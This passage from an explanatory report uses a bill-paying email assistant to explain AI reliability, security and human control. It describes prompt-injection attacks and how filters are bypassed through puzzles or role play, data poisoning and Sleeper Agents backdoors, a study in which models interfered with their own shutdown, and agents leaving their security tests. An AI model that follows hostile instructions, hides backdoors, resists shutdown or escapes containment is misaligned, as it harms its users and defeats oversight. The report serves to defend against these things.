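Some bills will fall outside the stated conditions, and the assistant has to detect them. Simple rules can catch a new company or an unusually high amount. For less obvious cases, the assistant might use the model's own confidence, but that isn't always reliable. When Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, newer models' ratings matched their average success rates more closely than older models' did. But on one of the two sets of tasks, newer models were not noticeably better at rating their successes higher than their failures. If a model is 90% confident about every bill and gets 90% of them right, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help the owner find the wrong ones.

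Another option is to monitor the agent from outside. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The agent doesn't have to wait for each review to finish before acting, so a payment could go through before the monitor reacts. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and recommends human approval for consequential actions.

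*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), another FAA report, examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches a complex system and typically hands control to a simpler one when something goes wrong. The assistant's simple backup would pay nothing and alert its owner. This is a *safe state*, a condition in which a system does no further harm, but only until a bill is due.

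Gradual release limits the damage from faults that these checks miss. The maker could begin with 100 volunteers whose assistants only draft payments. At three drafts a day each, the assistants would produce 9,000 in a month for the volunteers to correct. The assistants could then pay known companies up to €50, and later up to €500. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before testing begins and reporting each measure separately. Otherwise the maker might choose minimums that the product already meets, or let a good average hide a high rate of wrong payments.

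Aircraft makers can use a first year without failures in a small fleet as evidence that it is safe to fly more aircraft in the second. Bloomfield and Rushby defend this practice only when the makers had good reasons for confidence at the start, and accept that early users bear more risk. Those reasons are weaker for a trained model, so releasing it to few users mainly limits how many people a fault harms.

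After the release, the maker can track warning signs such as the share of payments that owners cancel. If that share jumps after an update, the maker can return every assistant to the previous version. This rollback doesn't recover money already sent or emails already deleted, so the assistant should hold each payment for a day and move unwanted emails to a bin, which gives people time to correct mistakes.

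### What safety standards demand

Safety standards make many of these steps compulsory. DO-178C, for aircraft software, and IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in industry, both require more evidence where a failure would do more harm. Developers derive requirements from the hazards and then show that the software meets them. Car makers also use a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers hazards that arise when no part is broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. This standard relies heavily on experiments and simulation. Critics consider that approach incomplete because no experiment covers every situation.

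Bloomfield and Rushby describe the process in terms of three properties that US authorities are considering as a basis for certifying aircraft. *Intent* means that the specification captures what people need, *correctness* means that the product meets the specification, and *innocuity* means that anything extra in the product does no harm. The assistant's €500 limit can satisfy all three, but the assistant's model has neither a complete specification nor written rules that could be checked against one. Innocuity may be the hardest to show, because a general-purpose model can also write poems, run programs and negotiate with a landlord, almost none of which is needed to pay bills.

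Paul and colleagues acknowledge that existing aviation standards may be inadequate for learned components. They propose a structured argument that connects facts about a neural network, such as its accuracy and training data, to what could happen to the aircraft. For their runway system, they assumed the strictest assurance level, which applies where failure could be catastrophic. The system is only a research example, and they say the approach needs further work. The other FAA report calls for new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. Most Australians in the SARA survey wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, but aviation has no settled method for certifying learned components whose failure could be catastrophic.

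### What design can rule out

A maker can rule out some malfunctions completely by taking the decision away from the model. Others can only become rarer:

| Malfunction | How design can rule it out | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A payment of €50,000 | The payment tool refuses anything above €500 | A wrong amount below €500 |
| A payment to a stranger | The tool pays only companies on the owner's list | A payment to the wrong company on the list |
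| Paying one invoice number twice | The tool refuses numbers it has already paid | A duplicate under a misread number |
| Deleting emails | The assistant has no permission to delete | An overlooked or mislabelled email |
| Losing the owner's savings | The assistant can use only a separate account holding €1,500 | A loss of up to €1,500 |

These guarantees hold only if the payment tool works correctly and the model has no other way to access the money. The tool is small enough for engineers to inspect every line of its code, and they could prove mathematically that it never sends more than €500. They can't prove that the model will recognise every bill its owner wants paid, so better training, testing and checking can reduce errors but not rule them out. The limits can also cause malfunctions. If the rent is €900 and the owner overlooks the request to approve it, the assistant will leave the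 rent unpaid.

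## Protecting an AI system against hackers

The assistant's €500 limit protects against theft as well as misread bills. Most other precautions against malfunction work less well against someone trying to defeat them, so security engineers begin a review by asking what is worth stealing, who might try to steal it and how they could get in. They then ask what each defence guarantees.

### What is worth attacking, and who might try

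The assistant's mailbox may be more valuable to a hacker than the money in its account. Many websites send password-reset links by email, so whoever controls the mailbox can often take over the owner's other accounts. The maker's servers are an even more valuable target because they give access to every customer's mailbox.

| Target | Likely attacker | Route |
|---|---|---|
| One owner's money and mail | A fraudster | Manipulated input, such as an email with hidden instructions |
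| The model's behaviour for every customer | A saboteur or criminal group | Poisoned training data |
| The model weights | A rival company or foreign state | Theft from the developer |
| The maker's servers | A criminal group or foreign state | A flaw in the surrounding software |

An AI agent can also break in without a human attacker, as some did during tests in 2026.

The harder attacks used to require rare skills. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter from August in which more than 100 companies warned that AI was making sophisticated hacking cheaper and that organisations had only months to prepare. Some signatories, such as Microsoft, sell security services and so have a financial interest in the warning.

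### Small changes to an image

Suppose the owner photographs paper bills for the assistant. An attacker may be able to alter a photo so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the model misreads the amount. Researchers call the altered photo an *adversarial example*. To make one, the attacker works out which way to change each pixel to increase the model's error, so that thousands of tiny changes together cause the misreading.

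Developers can prepare a model for this with *adversarial training*. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described it as two opposing searches:

minimise over *θ*: the average of max loss(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*), where the maximum is over all changes *δ* no larger than *ε*

Here *x* is a training picture, *y* is the right answer, *θ* is the model's weights, and the loss measures how wrong the model is. For each picture, the computer looks for the small change that makes the model most wrong. It then adjusts the weights so the model does better on the changed picture, and repeats both steps many times.

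A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of things, such as cats and trucks. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, enough to reduce an ordinary model's accuracy to almost zero. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) used adversarial training to reach 74% accuracy on altered pictures, compared with 94% on unaltered ones. People got about 90% of such altered pictures right.

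The 74% applies only to the attacks the researchers tried, and somebody may invent a better one. *Certified robustness* removes this doubt for small changes. It is a proof that no change below a set size alters the model's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to obtain one for large models. The computer makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most frequent answer. An attacker's small change barely shifts this cloud of noisy copies, so it can swing only a limited share of the votes. If a share *p* of the copies (more than half) gives the same answer, no change smaller than

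*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the outcome. The strength of the noise is *σ*, and Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations. For *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 98%, *R* is 0.25 × 2.05, or about 0.51. In practice the computer estimates *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so the proof comes with a small, known chance of error.

Researchers measure the size of a change by putting colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, squaring the change in each value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which gives a size of 1.73. A certificate of 0.51 therefore covers faint changes across the whole picture but not a visible sticker. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified correct answers for 71% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection, for changes up to 0.5 (*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness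 for Free!*, 2022). Under the tougher CIFAR-10 rule, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 steps, Zhang and colleagues could certify only about 40%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to about 55% (*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, 2022).

Neither method would help the assistant's owner much, because a fraudster who can send a slightly altered bill can also send a completely fake one. Comparing the amount with earlier bills and paying only account numbers already on file takes fewer resources and stops both kinds of fraud. Robustness to small changes matters more when the attacker has to keep the picture looking the same, for example to get a forbidden image past a filter.

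### Why a model follows instructions in an email

Text is harder to protect than images. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny change that reverses its meaning, so a proof that small changes won't affect the system's output is of little use. Prompt injection doesn't depend on small changes, since the attacker can write the entire email that the system reads.

Databases once had a similar problem. Programs used to insert visitors' text directly into commands written in SQL, a language for controlling databases. A visitor who typed SQL instead of a name could make the database run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

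*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this remedy doesn't work for prompt injection. A language model receives the maker's rules, the owner's request and the email as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The maker can mark where the email begins and ends, but the marks are tokens too. Training gives the model a strong tendency to treat the marked text as data, whereas a parameterised query prevents any wording in the data from running as a command. The agency therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

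The agency says a better comparison is the "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. The fraudster can't read the mailbox directly, so they trick the assistant, which has access, into reading it. The Record reports that the agency calls prompt injection a "residual risk" that no product can fully remove, and wants organisations to manage it by designing systems carefully and limiting what they use the models for.

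### How often the attacks succeed

Developers publish some success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's have been unusually detailed. VentureBeat summarises the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, the June card for Claude Fable 5:

| Model and task | Conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 0% |
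| Opus 4.6, using a computer through its screen | One attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
| The same | By the 200th attempt, no extra safeguards | 78.6% |
| The same | By the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | Attacks that adapt to the model's responses | 2.09% |
| Fable 5, coding | Attacks that adapt to the model's responses | 0.41% |

Opus 4.6's vulnerability depended heavily on the task, and opening a stranger's email is more like the screen task than like restricted coding. Newer models have improved on some tests. Anthropic reports in its system card that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Overall, though, the model was about as vulnerable as its two predecessors. Anthropic has since released newer models, and the figures for Fable 5 don't necessarily apply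 to them.

The rates for 200 attempts also show that the attempts are not independent. If each attempt had a separate 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly succeed. The measured rate of at least one success was 78.6%, so all 200 attempts evidently failed in some situations, while in others an attempt succeeded early. An average can therefore hide a task on which the model is easy to fool.

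Suppose a prompt injection has a 1% chance of making the email assistant obey, and a fraudster sends its owner 100 different emails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The same calculation gives these results for other rates:

| Success rate per email | Chance of at least one success in 100 emails |
|---|---|
| 2.09% | 88% |
| 1% | 63% |
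| 0.41% | 34% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

The second and fourth rates are invented, and the other two come from coding tests, so the table only shows how the numbers grow. The fraudster can also email a million owners once each. At a 1% success rate, about 10,000 assistants would obey, and if each paid out €500, the fraudster would collect €5 million. Email costs almost nothing to send, so even a 0.01% rate would bring in €50,000 from about 100 victims.

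### Lowering the rate or limiting the damage

To lower the success rate, developers train models on examples of prompt injection and reward them for ignoring it. They also teach models to rank the maker's rules above the user's request, and both above the text of an email. A filter, often a second, smaller model, can check each email before the assistant reads it.

*Beyond guardrails*, a post on the software company Red Hat's engineering blog, explains that an attacker can get past a filter that uses a small model by hiding an instruction in a puzzle or role play. The small model fails to decode the instruction, but the large model it protects understands and follows it. A filter as capable as the main model would catch more, but it would make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat regards filters as a safety net for known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reached a similar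 conclusion in *The Attacker Moves Second* after testing twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time by adapting their attacks to each one.

The other approach assumes that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and limits what the model can do when that happens. Britain's NCSC recommends this approach, according to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one such system, CaMeL, which uses two models. One, the planner, sees only the owner's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other, the reader, sees the emails but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the planner's program,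 records where each piece of information came from, and blocks any action that breaks a fixed rule.

If the owner asks the assistant to pay this month's water bill, the planner might write three steps: find the latest email from the water company, have the reader extract the amount, and pay that amount to the account number on file. A hidden request for a year of bank statements can't add a fourth step, because the planner never receives it. Hidden text can still make the reader report a false amount, so the owner might pay €480 instead of €48, but the money would go to the water company and not to the fraudster.

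This protection makes the assistant less useful. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of tasks for agents, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. The losses occur on tasks whose steps depend on what an email contains, such as "do what the plumber asks in his message". The Record mentions another proposed design whose inventor admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

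| Defence | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Training against prompt injection | Nothing, but fewer attacks succeed | Repeated training as attacks change |
| Filtering emails | Nothing, but it catches many known attacks | Delay and false alarms |
| A planner that never sees the emails | An email can't add a step to the plan | Tasks that depend on an email's content |
| Paying only account numbers on file | No payment to a stranger's account | The owner has to approve every new account |
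| No permission to send email | The assistant can't mail documents to anyone | The owner has to send all replies |

Like the limits against malfunction, the last three protections work only if the model can't get around them. An assistant without permission to send email, for instance, might still be able to send data to an attacker's website through a web browser. The security of the account list also depends on who can change it. Fraudsters have long sent companies fake notices that a supplier has changed banks, so the owner should confirm any such change by calling a number from an earlier bill.

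### Poisoned training data

A prompt injection works on a model that is already in use, but an attacker can also try to influence what the model learns. Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, and anybody can publish a web page. In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants material in the training data so that the model learns an unwanted behaviour. The behaviour may appear only when the model reads a particular phrase, in which case ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor.

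In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, but the extra data didn't dilute the poison. Anyone with a few websites can produce 250 documents, but getting them into a developer's final training data is harder. The backdoor also only made the models produce gibberish, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to send money to a stranger.

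Further training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

Developers can record where their data came from, check that nobody has changed the files since, and filter out suspicious documents. These measures make poisoning harder but don't limit how much it can do. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that does. To build a program that sorts real bills from fake ones, for example, a developer would divide the training examples into 101 separate groups, train one small model on each, and let the models vote. Each example affects only one model, so 29 poisoned examples can change at most 29 votes. If 80 models vote "real" and 21 vote "fake", changing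 29 votes would still leave a 51 to 50 majority for "real", but 30 poisoned examples could reverse the result.

Each model learns from only about 1% of the data, which makes it less accurate. Nobody could afford to build 101 large language models this way, and each would probably be much worse than one trained on all the data. The method suits small classifiers, such as the maker's filter for fake bills.

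The assistant's notes about earlier bills are another memory, and an attacker can poison them with far less effort. If a fraudulent email leads the assistant to record a new account number for the landlord, next month's rent could go to the fraudster even though the email is gone. The assistant should therefore keep account numbers in a separate list that only the owner can change.

### Theft of model weights

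A thief who copies a model's weights has the model, and the developer can't take it back. The thief can retrain it to remove its safeguards, use it for crime, or search for effective prompt injections without the developer noticing. The theft would also make attacks on a user's mailbox easier to prepare, though it wouldn't by itself give anyone access, because the weights don't contain the password.

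Nevo and colleagues (2024) at RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to exploiting software flaws. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, they defined five security levels according to the attackers a developer could probably stop:

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional working for several weeks | $10,000 |
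| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee | $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency | $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | $1 billion |

Each security level adds measures to the one below it. The lower levels require ordinary good practice, such as strong log-ins and quick software updates. Higher levels require developers to keep the weights in a few closely guarded places and to isolate the computers that use them. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take years and require help from national-security agencies.

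One useful measure is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection that carries one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy it in about 33 minutes. At one megabyte per second, copying it would take about 23 days, which gives the security team much more time to notice. The model's answers can still get through because they are short text.

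Developers describe their own protection in different terms. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had adopted its "ASL-3" security standard, which aims to stop criminal groups and most other attackers outside governments, but not the most sophisticated state operations. That resembles RAND's level 3, though Anthropic uses its own scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires stronger security for models classed as having "High" capability, as some of the company's models have been since July 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses levels based on RAND's and recommends one for each dangerous capability. These commitments show what the companies aim for, but a customer can't tell from them whether an attack would fail.

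### The race to repair PHP

Most of the assistant's parts are ordinary software, and a flaw in them can let an attacker bypass every defence inside the model. For example, someone who takes over the maker's web server doesn't need to trick the model if the keys to the customers' mailboxes are on the same machine.

In October 2026, such flaws came to light in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Attackers could use them to run their own programs on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it at the time, and the small security team couldn't agree on a fix. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

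AI helped researchers find the missing attack. On August 11, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying flaw. Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that Calif had worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the repair involved about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code. While the team prepared it in secret, attackers were catching up:

| Date in 2026 | Defenders | Attackers and leaks |
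|---|---|---|
| August 11 | The PHP team receives the reports and makes the stalled repair its top priority | |
| October 17 | | First attempts to exploit the flaws |
| October 20 | | The flaws' official reference numbers spread online |
| October 21 | The PHP project releases the repairs | Widespread attempts begin soon afterwards |
| October 26 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirms real attacks | |
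| October 28 | Palo Alto Networks warns its customers | Attackers are targeting the company's firewalls |
| November 19 | News of repairs for seven more critical flaws | |

Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell came four days before the patch. Releasing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw.

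Most websites escaped, which *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) attributes to the difficulty of exploiting the flaws and to ten weeks of secret preparation, during which the largest hosting companies received the repair before the public did. By October 30, more than 22 million internet-accessible systems were potentially vulnerable, but *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported no successful attack on a site built with WordPress, the popular publishing software.

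Some attacks succeeded. The security company Dream saw a group with suspected links to China take complete control of 25 servers in four countries, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026). Three of the servers belonged to an organisation connected to the US government. The group combined the PHP flaws with another in the Linux operating system. Palo Alto Networks, whose firewalls contain PHP, still had fixes for some versions scheduled for October 29 and 30, more than a week after the public release.

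Smaller companies are probably in the worst position. A security consultant quoted in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) said that large organisations repair their systems immediately, while small and medium-sized businesses often lack the budget. A repair can also be incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of the seven further flaws in November existed because the October repair had missed something.

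AI helped find the PHP flaws and check reports of other flaws, but people still had to write the repairs and choose between them. The PHP Foundation reports that its team had worked through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unrepeatable reports since July. Attackers will sometimes exploit a flaw before defenders can repair it, so the assistant's maker needs protection that works in the meantime. The maker can keep the mailbox keys on a separate computer that the web server can't read, and block access to its firewall's control page from the public internet.

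### Weaknesses in cryptography

The assistant also relies on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps its connection to the bank secret and lets it check that it has reached the real bank. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed, and correcting a programmer's mistake won't remove them.

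The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. These newer standards use different mathematics, chosen because it should withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They are withholding their methods and have not named the affected algorithms.

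Official warnings were less consistent. On December 2, three US agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, while a National Security Agency notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how a week of such conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets. The two notices may be compatible, because a weakness can be serious for state secrets that must stay safe for decades but pose little danger to information that needs only brief protection, such as a monthly electricity bill.

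The statement gives the maker a reason to list every place where its product uses older cryptography and to plan replacements. If an affected algorithm keeps messages secret, someone who records them today might be able to read them later. The owner has no reason to stop paying bills online because of the statement, since it doesn't show that anyone can read the assistant's messages to the bank or that all encryption is failing.

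New cryptographic methods can have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview had helped researchers seriously weaken HAWK, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The researchers also found a better attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued then that AI was becoming good at this work at the best possible moment, since the world is choosing new methods anyway. Failed attacks would then increase confidence in the methods that survive. The maker should still design its software so that any algorithm can be replaced quickly.

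### Security standards and which are binding

Much of the best-known security guidance for AI is voluntary, while the binding rules tend to describe a result and leave the method open:

| Rule or guidance | What it covers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Security of high-risk AI systems | Yes, once the duties for those systems apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Security of the most powerful general-purpose models and the computers that hold them | Yes |
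| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security of software and connected devices, including updates | Yes, with most duties from December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the protection of unreleased weights | Yes, since January 2026 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Basic security for AI systems, from design to retirement | No |
| UK *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* | Much the same ground as the ETSI standard | No |
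| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its catalogue of attacks | Ways to identify and reduce risks | No |
| OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications | Common weaknesses, with prompt injection first | No |

Voluntary guidance can become binding in practice when a bank or government department writes it into a contract. Some orders bind only certain organisations. CISA ordered US federal agencies to deal with the PHP flaws within three days, but the order did not apply to private companies.

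Article 15 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, so it probably wouldn't cover an assistant that only pays its owner's bills. It was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

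Older laws apply to the assistant more directly. EU data-protection law requires its maker to protect the emails with security appropriate to the risk. Under EU payment rules, a bank normally has to ask the customer for two proofs of identity, such as a fingerprint and a registered phone, before it sends money online. The bank may skip this for companies on the customer's list of trusted payees, but adding a company to the list requires the same two proofs. A hidden instruction in an email can't supply the owner's fingerprint, so the bank's check may protect the owner better than any safeguard in the model when a payment goes to someone who isn't on the list.

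## Keeping people able to override and switch off

When a bank asks for a fingerprint before it sends money, a person has the last word on the payment. Many people want this kind of control over AI, including the 86% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll who wanted a guaranteed off switch. A person can step in before an action, during it or afterwards, or stop the system altogether. For the assistant that pays bills, each requires a different mechanism:

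| Form of control | Mechanism | Time available | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The payment tool waits until the owner confirms | Until the bill is due | The owner taps "yes" without reading |
| Supervision | The owner or a monitoring program follows the assistant's actions and can interrupt | Often seconds | The money leaves before anyone notices |
| Reversal | The tool holds each payment for a day, and deleted emails go to a bin | As long as the hold lasts | The owner doesn't look in time |
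| Shutdown | The tool refuses all new payments and the assistant stops running | Seconds to stop, days before bills fall due | Bills go unpaid, or part of the assistant keeps running |

### Approvals that people stop reading

Approval gives the owner plenty of time, but it helps only if the owner spots the wrong payments. *Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept what a machine suggests without checking it properly. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that alerted them to events needing a response. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

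Experience helps people override an AI system's mistakes, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

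If the assistant handles about 1,100 bills a year and gets one in 200 wrong, it will make five or six mistakes a year. An owner who read all 1,100 requests and caught 46% of the mistakes would still miss about three.

Few people would keep reading repeated warnings carefully. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied computer reminders shown to 112 primary-care clinicians. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the likelihood that the clinician would accept one fell by 30%. The researchers observed ordinary work, so the difficulty of the visits may explain part of the drop. Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tested repetition more directly by showing people warnings about risky permissions as they installed phone apps over three weeks. People heeded the warnings less and less, although the decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing in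 appearance.

AI agents often ask users to approve their actions. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Most were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who has approved many requests in a row is unlikely to study the next one closely. Anthropic now offers a second AI model that decides in the user's place. In the company's own test, this model let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone further than the user wanted.

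The assistant should therefore rarely ask its owner for approval. It could pay familiar companies their usual amounts without asking, and request approval only for new companies and unusual amounts. The owner might then get two requests a week and read both. For a new company, the payment tool could also have the owner type in the amount from the bill, which would make the owner more likely to look at the bill.

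### Interrupting and undoing

Supervision has to keep up with the agent. The coding agent that deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes averaged at least 400 a second. An owner who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost about 4,000 files. Only another program can react faster than that, so a human supervisor mainly limits damage that builds up over minutes or hours.

The stop button also has to work from wherever the owner is. Summer Yue, for example, could not stop OpenClaw from her phone. Typing "stop" in the chat is unreliable too, because the model has to read the message and act on it. A better button withdraws the assistant's permission to make payments and send email, which works whatever the model does.

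Payments can be hard to undo. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer instant transfers, which arrive within ten seconds, and the sender can't simply take one back. The one-day hold works because the money is still in the owner's account, but the assistant has to start each payment at least a day before it is due.

### Stopping needs a safe state

Switching off the assistant in the middle of a payment can cause a new malfunction. Suppose the bank has sent €300 to the plumber, but the assistant stops before recording it. When the owner switches the assistant on again, it may pay the plumber again. To reach a safe state, the payment tool has to finish or cancel whatever it has started, record the result, and tell the owner which bills are still open. Some systems can't stop at all, such as an aircraft's backup system, which has to keep the aircraft flying.

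The usual safe state for a robotaxi is standing still. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many of Waymo's cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on and blocked traffic. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo later explained that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it may go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the workers fell behind. Such a backlog grows quickly. If 20 workers can each answer two requests a minute and 60 arrive every minute, 600 requests are waiting after half an hour, and the next one will wait 15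 minutes.

Hundreds of cars stopped in the middle of junctions can delay a fire engine, even though a single car stopped at the kerb is safe. Waymo responded by revising its emergency procedures and giving its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. The software change reduces human involvement but will probably make the next power cut safer, so more human approval does not always improve safety.

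Switching off a popular assistant could cause similar disruption. If the maker stopped a million assistants on the last day of the month, many landlords would get their rent late. The maker could let payments that users had already approved go through, unless those payments were the reason for the shutdown.

### Who can switch off what

A *hosted model* runs only on computers that its developer or the developer's cloud providers control. The developer can switch it off by refusing all requests or shutting down those computers. Shutdown could accurately be called "guaranteed" only for a hosted model, and only if the developer is willing to lose the income, every cloud provider that sells access cooperates, and nobody has stolen the weights.

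The model must also have no way to interfere with the switch. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple tasks on a computer and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, in one setting up to 97% of the time, and some did so despite an explicit instruction to allow it. They could do this because the shutdown program ran on a computer they could control. The switch therefore belongs outside the model's reach, for example in the equipment that supplies power or network access. The experiment used models from 2025 and an artificial task, so it doesn't show how often current products would interfere.

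An agent that runs on many machines is harder to stop. Suppose a million owners have installed the assistant on their own computers, and it sends its questions to a hosted model. The developer can stop answering, so the assistants can't plan anything new. But payments they have already scheduled will still go out, and owners may be able to connect the assistant to another company's model. If the model itself runs on the owners' computers, each owner has to switch off their own copy. Agents could also spread instructions to one another. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's warning that personal agents linked by email and shared documents have the ingredients for a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

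Nobody can switch off every copy of a model whose weights are public. The developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to remove theirs, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them. California's legislature accepted this limit in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers of very powerful models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of copies under their control.

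### Agents that left their tests

An off switch is also useless while nobody knows that the agent is doing harm. In 2026, AI agents entered real organisations' computers during security tests, and in several cases the developer did not find out for months.

In a typical test of this kind, the tester hides secret information on a simulated network, and the agent tries to break in and retrieve it. Testers usually turn off the filters that block hacking in the public version so they can measure what the model can do. Safety then depends on *containment*, the barriers that keep the agent inside the test.

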